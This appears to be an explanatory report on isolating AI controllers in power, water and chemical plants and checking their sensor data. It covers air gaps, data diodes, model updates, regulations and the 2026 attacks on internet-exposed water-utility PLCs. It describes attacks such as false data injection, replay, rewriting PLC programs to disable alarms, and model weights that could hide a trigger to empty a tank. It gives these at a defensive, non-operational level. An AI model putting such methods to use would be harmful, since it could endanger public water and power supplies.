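# Air-gapping and sensor cross-validation for AI systems that control critical infrastructure

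## What does AI do in power, water and industrial plants, and how can it be misled?

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, networks and devices that monitor and run physical equipment, such as the pumps of a water works, the breakers of a power grid or the valves of a chemical plant. For decades, OT has run on fixed rules that engineers wrote and tested. Plant owners are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), mostly models that learn from a plant's past data or from a simulation of the plant. Some of these models recommend equipment settings, while others change the settings without human approval.

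A wrong setting can overflow a tank or spoil drinking water. Proposals for AI in operational technology (OT) often include two protections, isolation and sensor cross-validation. Isolation means cutting the AI's control network off from the internet. Its strict form, an air gap, allows no wired or wireless connection to outside networks. A weaker form, segmentation, divides the network into zones and controls the connections between them. Sensor cross-validation (the sensor check) tests each reading against other sensors and a physical model before the AI uses it. The physical model is a set of equations that calculate what the reading should be from the other readings and the commands sent.

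Early OT was isolated by default and ran its own protocols on specialised hardware, according to the US standards institute NIST in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. Low-cost Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless devices have since replaced much of that equipment, giving plants remote access but leaving them less isolated.

### From the sensor to the valve

In a tank where the water should stay three metres deep, a sensor above the water measures the depth and converts it into an electric current. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020) describes a common convention in which 4 milliamps stands for the bottom of the sensor's range and 20 for the top. If the range runs from 0 to 4 metres, a depth of 3 metres gives 4 + 16 × ¾ = 16 milliamps.

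A converter turns the current into a number for the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or breakers. The PLC compares the number with its setpoint, the target value for the tank. If the depth has dropped below three metres, the PLC signals a motorised valve to let water in, and the sensor measures the new depth. This repeating cycle is called a control loop. According to NIST, one cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes.

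Operators monitor the tank through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that collects plant readings and lets people send commands. In one of NIST's examples, a control centre collects data from its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds and sends them new setpoints as needed. A distributed control system (DCS) does similar work at a single site, such as a refinery. A database called a historian stores past readings.

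An AI model usually takes its data from SCADA, the DCS or the historian, and doesn't measure the water directly. For example, it may forecast low demand overnight and output a new target water level of 2.8 metres. SCADA passes that setpoint to the PLC, which keeps the inlet valve shut until the level has fallen.

Before an AI system uses a reading to make a decision, the reading passes through a sensor, a converter, a programmable logic controller (PLC) and at least one network. A fault or an intruder could change it at any point, and many plants have no technical means of detecting the change. Ahmed and Zhou explain that without authentication, meaning proof of who sent a message, a PLC cannot confirm that a signal is genuine, and a valve cannot confirm that a command came from the right PLC. Authentication has spread slowly because control devices have little spare computing power and stay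 in service for 15 to 20 years.

Engineers sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue model, the standard way of layering plant networks. Sensors and valves sit at level 0, PLCs at level 1, and SCADA, the DCS and the operators' screens at level 2. Level 3 holds systems that serve the whole site, such as the historian. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, according to December 2025 guidance from the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and their allies. NIST recommends firewalls that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect to a PLC at level 1.

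### Advising, changing setpoints and driving equipment

AI can enter this chain in three roles, which differ in what comes between the model's output and the equipment. An advisory model produces a forecast or recommendation, which a person can act on or ignore. A model that changes setpoints sends a target to a conventional controller, which calculates how to move the equipment. A model in direct control sets the valve position or motor speed itself.

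TotalEnergies' refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, has tested AI in an advisory role. One of its units cracks heavy oil residues with heat, and drops in steam pressure there kept tripping a compressor and shutting the unit down. In a pilot with the automation company Honeywell, a machine-learning tool warned operators of five pressure drops, on average 12 minutes ahead, according to Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025). The warnings gave operators time to switch off less important equipment and keep the compressor running. Five events is a small sample, and the article gives no count of false alarms or missed drops.

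Power grids have similar tools. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a program used at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. The program recommends ways to re-route power to relieve overloaded lines, up to a day ahead, and the operators do the switching.

*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes a system at K-water, South Korea's state water company, that analyses plant data every one to five minutes and adjusts the treatment process without an operator. For example, the system controls the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and sink. The software reads the temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity of the incoming water and sorts the water into one of ten types. A regression model then predicts the right dose, and the dosing equipment applies it. Operators used to set the dose from laboratory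 tests and reference tables, and took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change. The system also outputs inlet-valve openings and mixer speeds, so it is close to the border between changing setpoints and driving equipment.

K-water tried the system at its Hwaseong plant and then extended it to 43 plants. Shin puts the saving at $6.79 million a year, on a project budget of $34.6 million. About half of that saving comes from cheaper inspection and fewer accidents, neither of which requires AI to control anything. Savings on chemicals account for $1.94 million. The total also looks more like a forecast than a measurement, because *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, published by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, gives nearly the same sum as a projection.

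The Swiss grid operator, Swissgrid, now uses an AI tool for a comparable job, selecting and activating control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance. The tool picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically while operators keep an overview.

The best-documented case of direct control is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The process has to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Conventional automation could not manage both as the weather changed, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

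The automation company Yokogawa replaced that manual work with reinforcement learning, a method in which an algorithm tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The algorithm trained on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed the valve settings it proposed and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. In January and February 2022, the system controlled the valves itself for 35 days, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification.

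Yokogawa (2023) then announced the system's permanent adoption after nearly a year of tests, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. It called this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning to control a plant directly. The amount of steam used to hold the liquid level fell by 40 per cent. By 2026 the system had run for more than four years, and the plant had traced no problems to the model.

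At Yokkaichi, fixed rules limit the model's output, and the older alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) remain active. Operators can switch the AI off and return to conventional operation, which presumably means adjusting these two valves by hand. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". All of this evidence comes from the vendor, its customer or coverage that the vendor sponsored, but four years of routine use is still stronger evidence than a short trial would be.

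A larger deployment followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025) reported that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, and it connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply.

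### How common is direct control?

Direct control by AI appears to be rare, though nobody seems to have counted it properly. IoT Analytics' *State of digital in process manufacturing*, a market study from May 2026, draws on a survey of 120 senior people in industries such as chemicals, oil and metals. Of these, 84 per cent had deployed process automation and 78 per cent advanced process control, a family of conventional methods that adjust several variables together. AI optimisation was the technology most often being explored, at 38 per cent, and the analysts describe deployment of AI as low.

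Other surveys give higher numbers for looser categories. In Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing*, 18 per cent of participants reported using "physical AI" or closed-loop systems, compared with 42 per cent for machine learning in general. Physical AI commonly includes robots, so the share of manufacturers whose learned models control a continuous process is probably smaller. A survey by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, covered in Industry Today's *Global Autonomous Adoption*, put companies at 3.52 on a five-level scale of autonomy. The companies rated themselves, and a plant can reach a high level with conventional automation.

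*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a study from Delft University of Technology, describes the first AI tools in grid control rooms as assistants that supply context and recommendations. Swissgrid's tool already does more than that. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Robert Lee (2026), who heads the industrial security company Dragos, writes that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee's company sells monitoring for such sites and benefits from concern about this shift, but the deployments at Yokkaichi and Fadhili fit his description.

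### Four ways to a wrong action

Return to the water tank, and suppose that it overflows. The cause could be any of four things, and they call for different defences.

An intruder may have sent a command. Someone who gains access to the SCADA software or the PLC can open the inlet valve or raise the setpoint above the rim without involving the AI. Ahmed and Zhou recount a similar attack on the Ukrainian power grid in December 2015, in which attackers took remote control of the SCADA system and cut off customers' power.

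Alternatively, an intruder may have falsified the reading. If the tank is full but the AI receives a reading of one metre, it responds as it should to a level of one metre. Engineers call this false data injection. In a variant called replay, the attacker sends recorded normal readings while the equipment does something else, so the operators' screens look normal too. The attacker does not always need the network. Researchers have shifted sensor readings with sound and with electromagnetic interference, which software that watches only network traffic can miss. Faking a convincing reading takes some knowledge of the plant, so it matters that several hostile groups have begun mapping control loops, according to Dragos's 2026 report, which Lee cites. They copy configuration files and alarm data to learn how the physical process works.

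The sensor may also have failed by itself because dirt covered it, a wire corroded, or its calibration drifted over months. The AI then receives the same wrong number that an attacker might have sent, and the number alone doesn't show the cause.

Finally, the AI may produce a bad output even when every reading is true and every command is authentic. Models lose accuracy when the plant changes or when conditions differ from the training data, a problem that the CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance lists as model drift. K-water trains on one to three years of records, which may well not include a once-in-twenty-years flood. The Yokkaichi model kept working after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, which is encouraging, but the result covers only one model on one column.

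A human supervisor is a limited safeguard. The operator probably sees the same false readings as the AI, and even when the readings are correct, has to tell the AI's mistakes from good but unfamiliar decisions. During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The run finished without trouble, so stopping the AI would have been unnecessary.

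Isolation and the sensor check each cover part of this ground:

| What goes wrong | Does isolation address it? | Does the sensor check address it? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder sends commands | Yes, if the intruder comes through an outside network | It does not block commands, but it may expose their effects |
| An intruder falsifies readings | Partly: it hinders remote intruders but not tampering at the sensor | Yes, unless the false values fit the physical model |
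| A sensor fails by itself | No | Yes, if the error is large enough to stand out |
| The AI errs on true readings | No | No |

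## How is an AI control network isolated, and what still has to cross the gap?

An air gap is the strictest way to isolate a plant's control network. The other options, roughly from strongest to weakest, are a data diode, exchange through a buffer zone, firewall segmentation and private links between sites. AI makes the choice harder, because a learned model needs plant data for training and has to be replaced when the plant changes.

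### Degrees of isolation

Data can cross an air gap only if a person carries it on a drive, or reads it off one computer and types it into another. An attacker on the internet therefore can't send commands to the plant or watch its readings. Malicious software can still get in on an infected drive, or on a device that left the factory with it installed. The gap may also close without the owner noticing, for instance when a contractor leaves a modem connected. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide written with four other US government bodies, warns that air gaps "can be bridged".

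The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a related measure called digital isolation in a 2022 draft of its cyber security guide. A device in digital isolation has no digital path to any other device, but analogue signals may still pass. A wire carrying 4 to 20 milliamps, like the one from the tank's level sensor, can deliver a single number but cannot carry a program, though the number can still be false.

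A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. In the form the NRC prefers, the protected side has only a transmitter and the outside has only a receiver, so no software setting can reverse the flow. Readings and alarms can leave the plant continuously, but nothing returns, including the acknowledgements that most network software relies on, so the sender cannot confirm that a message arrived. According to NIST, a diode between levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model may protect the SCADA software, PLCs and sensors from a compromise at any higher level. An intruder with full control of the company's business network could not send a command through the diode, but could read or alter the copied data outside.

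The NRC does not accept a diode as sufficient by itself. Attackers can bypass it through the supply chain, portable media, wireless devices or physical access to the site, and the diode cannot detect them once they are in.

A buffer zone, which engineers call a demilitarised zone (DMZ), is a small network between the plant and the business network. Servers in the zone hold copies of plant data, which office computers collect without contacting the control network. Files and commands can also travel inwards through a broker server that checks them. CISA strongly recommends that remote users enter only through a jump host, a hardened computer in the zone that can record what they do. This arrangement rules out direct connections from outside, so an intruder must first take over a server in the zone or steal a valid login. NIST warns that a poorly monitored zone can give intruders a route into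 the plant.

With firewall segmentation alone, computers on the two sides can exchange live data and commands directly over any connection the firewall's rules allow. The firewall blocks all other connections, such as an attempt to reprogram a PLC from an office laptop. But a basic firewall will pass a harmful command if it comes from an approved computer over an approved connection. NIST found that plants differ considerably in how they treat outgoing traffic, and it suggests making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic. Malicious software inside a plant often needs an outgoing connection to receive its instructions.

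Water companies and grid operators must also link pumping stations or substations that may be many kilometres apart. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts their traffic as it crosses the internet or a telecoms network. A private cellular network carries it over mobile equipment reserved for one company. Both allow live two-way traffic and make it hard for outsiders to read or change messages in transit. Neither prevents an attack that starts at one of the connected sites. NIST gives the example of a remote station where a padlock is almost the only protection for the network equipment, so someone who breaks it may gain access to part of the control network.

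This ranking is only approximate. A carefully configured firewall can protect a plant better than a buffer zone full of unpatched servers.

### What an AI system has to move

Training data is usually the largest flow. Models like K-water's learn from years of records, and a plant may want to send these to an outside developer. Because this data only leaves the plant, it cannot carry an attack in, but it can help someone plan one. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to protect network diagrams and control logic in particular, because these remain useful to attackers for years. Sensor readings lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may preserve their patterns for much longer. A diode does not prevent this exposure because it is designed to let data out.

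New models and software patches have to travel the other way. Vendors also need access in that direction for much of their support work, when an engineer logs in to diagnose a fault or change a setting. CISA notes that operators often open such connections only for a specified maintenance period, which leaves an intruder less time to use them.

Some products also depend on the cloud while they run, sending plant readings to the vendor's servers and receiving results seconds later. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that some control devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. A plant that buys such a device gives up some of its isolation, perhaps unintentionally.

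The degree of isolation determines how each of these flows can cross:

| What has to cross | Air gap | Outward data diode | Buffer zone | Firewall, VPN or private cellular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant data going out | By hand, with a delay | Live | Through a copy, with a short delay | Live |
| New models and patches coming in | By hand | By hand | Through a staging server | Directly, if the rules allow it |
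| Vendor support | Site visit | The vendor can watch remotely but must visit to change anything | Remote, through a jump host | Remote |
| Commands from an AI in the cloud | Impossible | Impossible | Possible through a broker | Possible |

### Why a controlling AI needs more than a diode

Suppose a waterworks sends its readings through an outward diode to a model in a vendor's data centre. The model forecasts low demand overnight and recommends a tank level of 2.8 metres. The recommendation appears on an office computer in the control room, and an operator who agrees with it types 2.8 into SCADA.

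The diode suits this kind of AI well because data leaves the plant in real time, and advice can return only through an operator who can refuse it. An intruder who took over the model could show the operator bad advice but could not open a valve directly. The protection therefore depends on the operator's judgement, and an operator who has accepted good advice for months may stop checking it.

An AI outside the isolated network that changes the setpoint itself cannot send its commands back through the diode. The owner could install a second diode pointing inwards, but that would also admit any command an outside intruder sent. The owner therefore has to run the AI on site, inside the isolated network, or keep an inbound path open.

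Running the model on site is often practical because training a model usually takes far more computing power than using it. A developer can train the model elsewhere, and the plant can run the finished version on a local server. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models. A local model also keeps working when the internet connection fails and avoids the delay of communicating with a distant server. But the plant has to maintain the hardware and bring in every update itself.

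If the AI stays outside, the plant can at least limit what the inbound connection can do. CISA suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. At the water works, the PLC could let the AI write only the tank's target level and reject any target above 3.2 metres. An intruder who took over the AI's server could move the water level within the permitted range, but could not reprogram the PLC over that connection as long as the permissions held. The connection would still be open day and night, and the plant would have to defend it for as long as the AI was in use.

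### Updating a model in an isolated plant

Suppose the water works has an air-gapped control network and an on-site model that sets the tank's target level. The model's choices have become less accurate since the company installed a larger pump. Its engineers could bring in a replacement model by combining CISA's and the NRC's advice on software updates with the testing advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC.

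Plant staff copy recent plant records to a drive and take them to the developer, who trains a new model on most of the records and tests it on the rest. The test shows whether the model predicts well on similar data, but not whether the records are accurate. If a level sensor had drifted by ten centimetres, the error would appear in both the training and test records, and the model would still pass.

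The developer then signs the finished file. Signing software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature, which the plant can check with a matching public key. The check confirms who signed the file, and it fails if even one number in the model has changed since. It doesn't detect faults introduced during training, because they were already in the file when the developer signed it. CISA reports that attackers have compromised trusted vendors' software updates, and a signature is weak protection if the attacker is already inside the vendor's network.

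Before the file enters the plant, staff scan it on a separate computer. The NRC draft calls for measures to ensure that an update contains no known malware and that nobody alters it in transit. A scanner can recognise malware that resembles earlier examples, but it may miss new malware. Staff can also open the file in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can watch what it does. AI models pose an additional problem because they consist largely of numbers set during training. A virus scanner looks for malicious code, so it cannot detect that a particular set of numbers will make the AI empty the tank under certain conditions.

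An authorised employee then carries the file across on a drive reserved for the purpose. CISA recommends encrypting the contents, restricting who may use such drives and auditing their use. An audit can reveal an unregistered drive or an unexplained transfer, but it may miss malware on the approved drive, which attackers have used to enter isolated networks. Checking the signature again on arrival would reveal a change to the model file, but not a separate malicious file on the drive.

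Engineers then test the model inside the plant, on a computer that controls nothing. They feed it last year's readings and compare its setpoints with the old model's. This can catch crashes, slow responses and simple mistakes such as reading centimetres as metres. However, the recorded readings don't change in response to the new model's decisions. If the new model chose a tank level of 2.4 metres on a night when the old one chose 2.8, the next morning's readings would still come from the tank that started at 2.8. They couldn't show whether the morning demand would have emptied a tank that started at 2.4.

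A simulator can answer that question if its equations match the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest starting with simple, quick tests and progressing to realistic ones, including tests with real control hardware. The model should move to the working plant only after those tests. Even a good simulator will miss a fault that depends on conditions nobody thought to simulate.

CISA also recommends that people from engineering, safety, operations and maintenance review any change before it goes ahead. The reviewers at the water works might notice that a level of 2.4 metres leaves too little water for firefighting, a requirement the developer may not know about. They are less likely to find a flaw inside the model, because they can examine its behaviour more easily than its reasoning.

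Engineers install the new model during planned maintenance and make a full backup immediately before and after. For the first few weeks, the new model can run alongside the old one without controlling anything, while engineers compare their outputs. This comparison can expose differences between the test computer and the real plant, such as a sensor that reports in a different format. It covers only the conditions that occur during those weeks, so engineers cannot learn from a winter trial how the model handles a summer drought.

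If the model later performs badly, the engineers can restore the previous version. An operator or an alarm must first notice the problem, though, and rollback can't undo an overflow that has already happened. CISA adds that some control devices can make only incomplete backups, or none. In this case the previous version also predates the new pump, so the plant may be better off returning to conventional control.

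A plant with a buffer zone could replace the drive with a staging server, which downloads each update and pushes it to the plant's computers so that they never contact the vendor. CISA recommends this setup for security software, whose vendors increasingly expect a cloud connection. The server could deliver models the same way, but the engineers would still need to sign, scan and test them.

### The December 2025 guidance

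CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint advice from nine agencies in seven countries, favors push-based or brokered designs, in which the plant sends out the data the AI needs. In a pull-based design, an outside AI might log in to the plant's historian every minute to fetch new readings, so the plant has to keep inbound access open. The agencies want to avoid this persistent access because anyone who compromises the AI system could use it too.

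Where data must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and staging areas whose contents the owner audits. They do not specify a hardware diode, so a firewall that permits only outgoing connections might also qualify. The firewall would be weaker protection because a configuration mistake could let connections in.

The agencies tell owners to ask vendors whether a product can run on site, or at least without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. They also recommend contracts that let the operator turn off AI features and that require vendors to explain where their models are hosted. These questions are easiest to ask before the purchase, when the buyer can still choose another vendor.

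The agencies advise owners to limit AI that acts on equipment "without a human in the loop", because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. The systems at K-water, Yokkaichi and Fadhili all act without approval for each step, so this advice applies to them. The agencies don't prohibit such systems, but they recommend safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as points where a person can intervene, along with a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

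All of this advice is voluntary. Its recommendations on network design mostly concern data leaving the plant, so they fit an advisory AI better than a controlling one. For an outside AI that sends commands back, the agencies offer no detailed design, only general precautions such as routing new connections through the existing buffer zone.

### What other standards ask for

The same agencies say that international AI standards mostly suit office systems. Plant owners therefore have to apply control network standards that were mostly not written for AI.

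NIST accepts that many plants need to connect their control network to the business network, for cost or convenience, and asks them to keep such connections few. It recommends routing all traffic between the two networks through a buffer zone and presents the data diode as an alternative to a firewall. A cloud-based AI could fit this scheme if all its traffic passed through the buffer zone.

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, takes a more graduated approach. It groups equipment into zones and defines four security levels, each stricter than the last. According to *Cybersecurity in Power Generation* (2024), a guide from Waterfall Security, which sells data diodes, the technical requirements fall under seven headings, including system integrity and user identification. An owner could put the AI server in one zone and the PLCs in another with a higher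 security level. How far to separate them would depend on the owner's risk assessment.

CISA's April 2026 guide assumes that an intruder has already got in. Under this principle, called zero trust, a system verifies each access request regardless of where it comes from. The guide still calls segmentation one of the most effective controls for OT and expects most data to flow outwards, but it tells buyers to avoid equipment whose security depends on an air gap or segmentation alone. An AI server inside an isolated network should therefore still check who is sending it data and restrict who can change its model.

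CISA also wants each zone to be able to keep its critical functions running without outside networks. Operators may need to cut connections quickly during an attack, which can stop production or cause an accident if the plant depends on those connections. CISA advises operators to work out which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. A plant that takes its setpoints from an AI in the cloud would also need to work out whether it can run without the AI, and for how long.

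Nuclear rules are the strictest of the four and the only ones with legal force. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) explains that a 2009 regulation requires every US power reactor to follow a cyber security plan that the NRC has approved. Operators typically base their plans on guidance such as the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, whose current revision the agency announced in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023). The 2022 draft of that revision numbers its levels in the opposite order to the Purdue model, with the most protected equipment at level 4. In the design it describes as acceptable, data may flow only outwards, from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2. In that design, an AI on the office network could receive data from the reactor's safety systems but could not send them a setpoint.

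NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, a paper from the US nuclear industry's trade association, reports that existing plants also keep their critical safety and security systems behind air gaps or hardware isolation devices. An NRC record shows that in 2020 the agency's independent advisory committee sought to make this isolation firmer by recommending one-way links, "not implemented in software", between the systems that matter most for safety and those that matter less.

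The rules may soon become more flexible. In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing detailed security instructions, including those on cyber security, with performance targets that each plant could meet in its own way. A draft guide from the same month, NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), covers reactors that follow a newer alternative to the 2009 regulation. It lists the diode as a device that operators may use. Operators who want remote control, autonomous operation or AI would have to analyse how an attacker could exploit these features and show that their network design is sufficient.

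That approach could in principle allow an AI with an inbound connection if the operator made a convincing case. The draft also recommends placing the most critical systems in simple zones with few functions, where unusual activity is easier to see. An AI server adds software and data traffic to any zone it joins, which is a good reason to give it its own zone.

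## Does keeping control systems off the internet prevent attacks?

Disconnecting controllers from the internet would have closed the main route that attackers used in their 2026 campaign against US water systems. Federal agencies documented the campaign in some detail, so it is good evidence of how such attacks work. It is weaker evidence of how many attacks isolation prevents, because nobody knows how often the same attackers tried plants with no exposed equipment.

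### The spring attacks on exposed controllers

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that six US government bodies published on 7 April, describes attacks on internet-connected PLCs since at least March. The victims included waterworks, energy companies and local governments, and some lost money or had their operations disrupted. The agencies blamed a group affiliated with Iran and thought the attacks had escalated because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

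The attackers rented servers abroad and ran the manufacturers' own software for programming PLCs. This software could connect from anywhere to a PLC that was open to the internet and poorly configured. They then copied the PLC's project file, which holds its control program and settings, and altered the data on operators' screens.

The FBI and its partners reported more serious changes when they updated the advisory on 22 July. Attackers had modified or deleted parts of control programs, which disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could reach an unsafe state without warning to the operators. At one site, the attackers loaded a program that kept some of the original logic but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The April advisory had confirmed attacks only on Rockwell Automation PLCs, and the update added PLCs from Siemens and Schneider Electric.

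This kind of access would also let an attacker remove some of the limits a plant can place on an AI. For example, a rule that makes a PLC reject any tank level above 3.2 metres is part of the PLC's program, so an attacker who can rewrite the program can delete the rule.

A group called CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had already used this method from November 2023 to compromise at least 75 PLCs of another make. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises a study of the group by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2023 the group was putting slogans on operators' screens. It then spent 18 months assembling more than 65 servers and the engineering software of several manufacturers, and moved on to rewriting control programs and faking the values that operators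 see. Because the software is genuine, its traffic resembles an engineer's normal session and is hard for a monitoring system to detect.

### Minnesota, 26 and 27 July

Four days after the update, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, Vicens (2026) reported for Reuters in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*. In the small city of Braham, an operator found on Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working, according to McLaughlin (2026) in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed.

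Other places had less trouble. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, which pump sewage up to a higher pipe. According to the security company Forescout, all of these sites used cellular connections, and staff ran the system by hand. The Hacker News (2026) reported that South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services running after the attack affected automated controls, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency to support its response.

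The state's IT agency counted a system among the 30 affected if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone lost water (Fortune, 2026). By Thursday of that week, no Minnesota community was still asking residents to change how they used their water.

On 30 July, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported similar attacks in at least seven states since 27 July. The attackers had changed the PLCs' network addresses and passwords. SCADA software looks for each PLC at a known address, so changing the address stops operators from monitoring the equipment. Even if they find the PLC again, the changed password prevents them from logging in to correct its settings.

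The harm this did depended on what the PLC was used for and whether staff could switch to manual operation. If a PLC that only reports a tank's level fails, operators can't read the level remotely, but they can send someone to check it. If a PLC that runs a pump fails, the water supply can stop. Utilities reported flooding and lost pressure to the FBI. Lost pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites.

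CISA (2026) issued its own alert the same day and said that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. SecureWorld's later *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports CISA as saying that none of the attacks caused significant disruption, and describes most of them as attempts at reconnaissance and access. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may differ only over what counts as significant. No source reports that the attacks made anyone ill, but a boil-water notice still disrupts the lives of the people who receive it.

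None of these federal notices mentions an AI controller. The attackers targeted ordinary PLCs, so the campaign is evidence only about the equipment that an AI would depend on. Like the operators, an AI at one of these plants could not have sent a setpoint to a PLC that had disappeared from the network, and it would have worked from false values if it took its data from a SCADA system that the attackers had altered.

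### The count of victims keeps rising

The published figures count different things:

| Date (2026) | Who counted | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Minnesota's IT agency | More than 30 | Community water systems in one state |
| 30 July | FBI and EPA | At least seven | States where water utilities reported incidents |
| 21 August | CISA | Over 100 | Internet-exposed water and wastewater systems targeted in July |
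| 9 December | Dragos, reported by NPR | Hundreds | US water facilities compromised over the summer |

CISA gave the first national figure, "over 100 internet-exposed systems", which Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes. Several headlines reported this as 100 water utilities, including SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. But one utility can own several exposed systems, and attackers don't succeed against every system they target. SecureWorld put the number of affected states at 12 or more by late August.

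The December figure comes from Dragos, whose research appears in NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026). Dragos found that two waves of attacks in July reached thousands of devices in more than two dozen countries, in oil and gas and manufacturing as well as water. The attacks on Minnesota were part of the first wave. In the second, shortly afterwards, the attackers used new malware to change machine settings instead of locking anyone out. They were apparently trying to disable alarms and push equipment towards its limits.

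Nobody reported this second wave for months. An operator who cannot log in knows at once that something is wrong, but one whose alarm limit has changed will notice only by happening to check it and remembering the old value. Dragos learned of the attacks only in November, after a self-described hacktivist group posted material about them online. The company examined the material and judged it genuine. Without that post, the public count might still be about 100.

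It is also uncertain whether these attacks were all part of one campaign. US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), but by December the government had still not formally accused anyone of the July attacks on water systems. Dragos attributes the second wave to a group that it distinguishes from CyberAv3ngers, and sees technical overlap between the two but no clear link. Several groups may have independently found the same weakness.

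### Cellular modems and exposed controllers

A cellular modem is a cheap way to connect a remote water tower or pumping station. If the modem has a public internet address and passes traffic straight to the PLC, anyone on the internet can try to connect to the PLC. CISA said that the attackers commonly got in through PLCs connected directly to a modem. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of these PLCs had no firewall or gateway between them and the modem.

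Some owners may not have known about the connection. CISA warned that operators, vendors and the contractors who install control systems had all fitted modems that might not appear in any records and that routine network scans could miss. It told even well-run utilities to check for them.

Contractors also reuse their designs. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups from outside suppliers, which may allow an attacker who succeeds against one customer to succeed against others. This may help explain how one weekend's attacks could affect 30 towns, though the agencies did not say that the Minnesota systems shared a supplier.

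Two companies scanned the internet for exposed controllers that week. On 30 July, Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) found 4,148 internet addresses where a Rockwell device responded, 2,945 of them in the United States. Three US cellular carriers accounted for 59 per cent of the worldwide total. Censys also found 4,117 exposed Siemens controllers of one series, 86 per cent of them in Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria. In each of those countries, most were on the leading mobile operator's network. The weakness therefore extends beyond American water companies.

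Forescout's scan on 3 August found 4,407 exposed Rockwell controllers, 2,844 of them in the United States, according to The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026). The companies behind the two scans probably searched or counted in different ways, so their figures cannot be used to judge whether the warnings worked. Compared directly, the figures would mean that American owners disconnected about 100 devices in four days, but also that exposure outside the United States rose by 30 per cent, from 1,203 to 1,563, which is hard to believe.

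Even a series of scans done the same way would need careful interpretation. A device may disappear from a scan because its owner put it behind a gateway, or because an attacker changed its address and cut it off.

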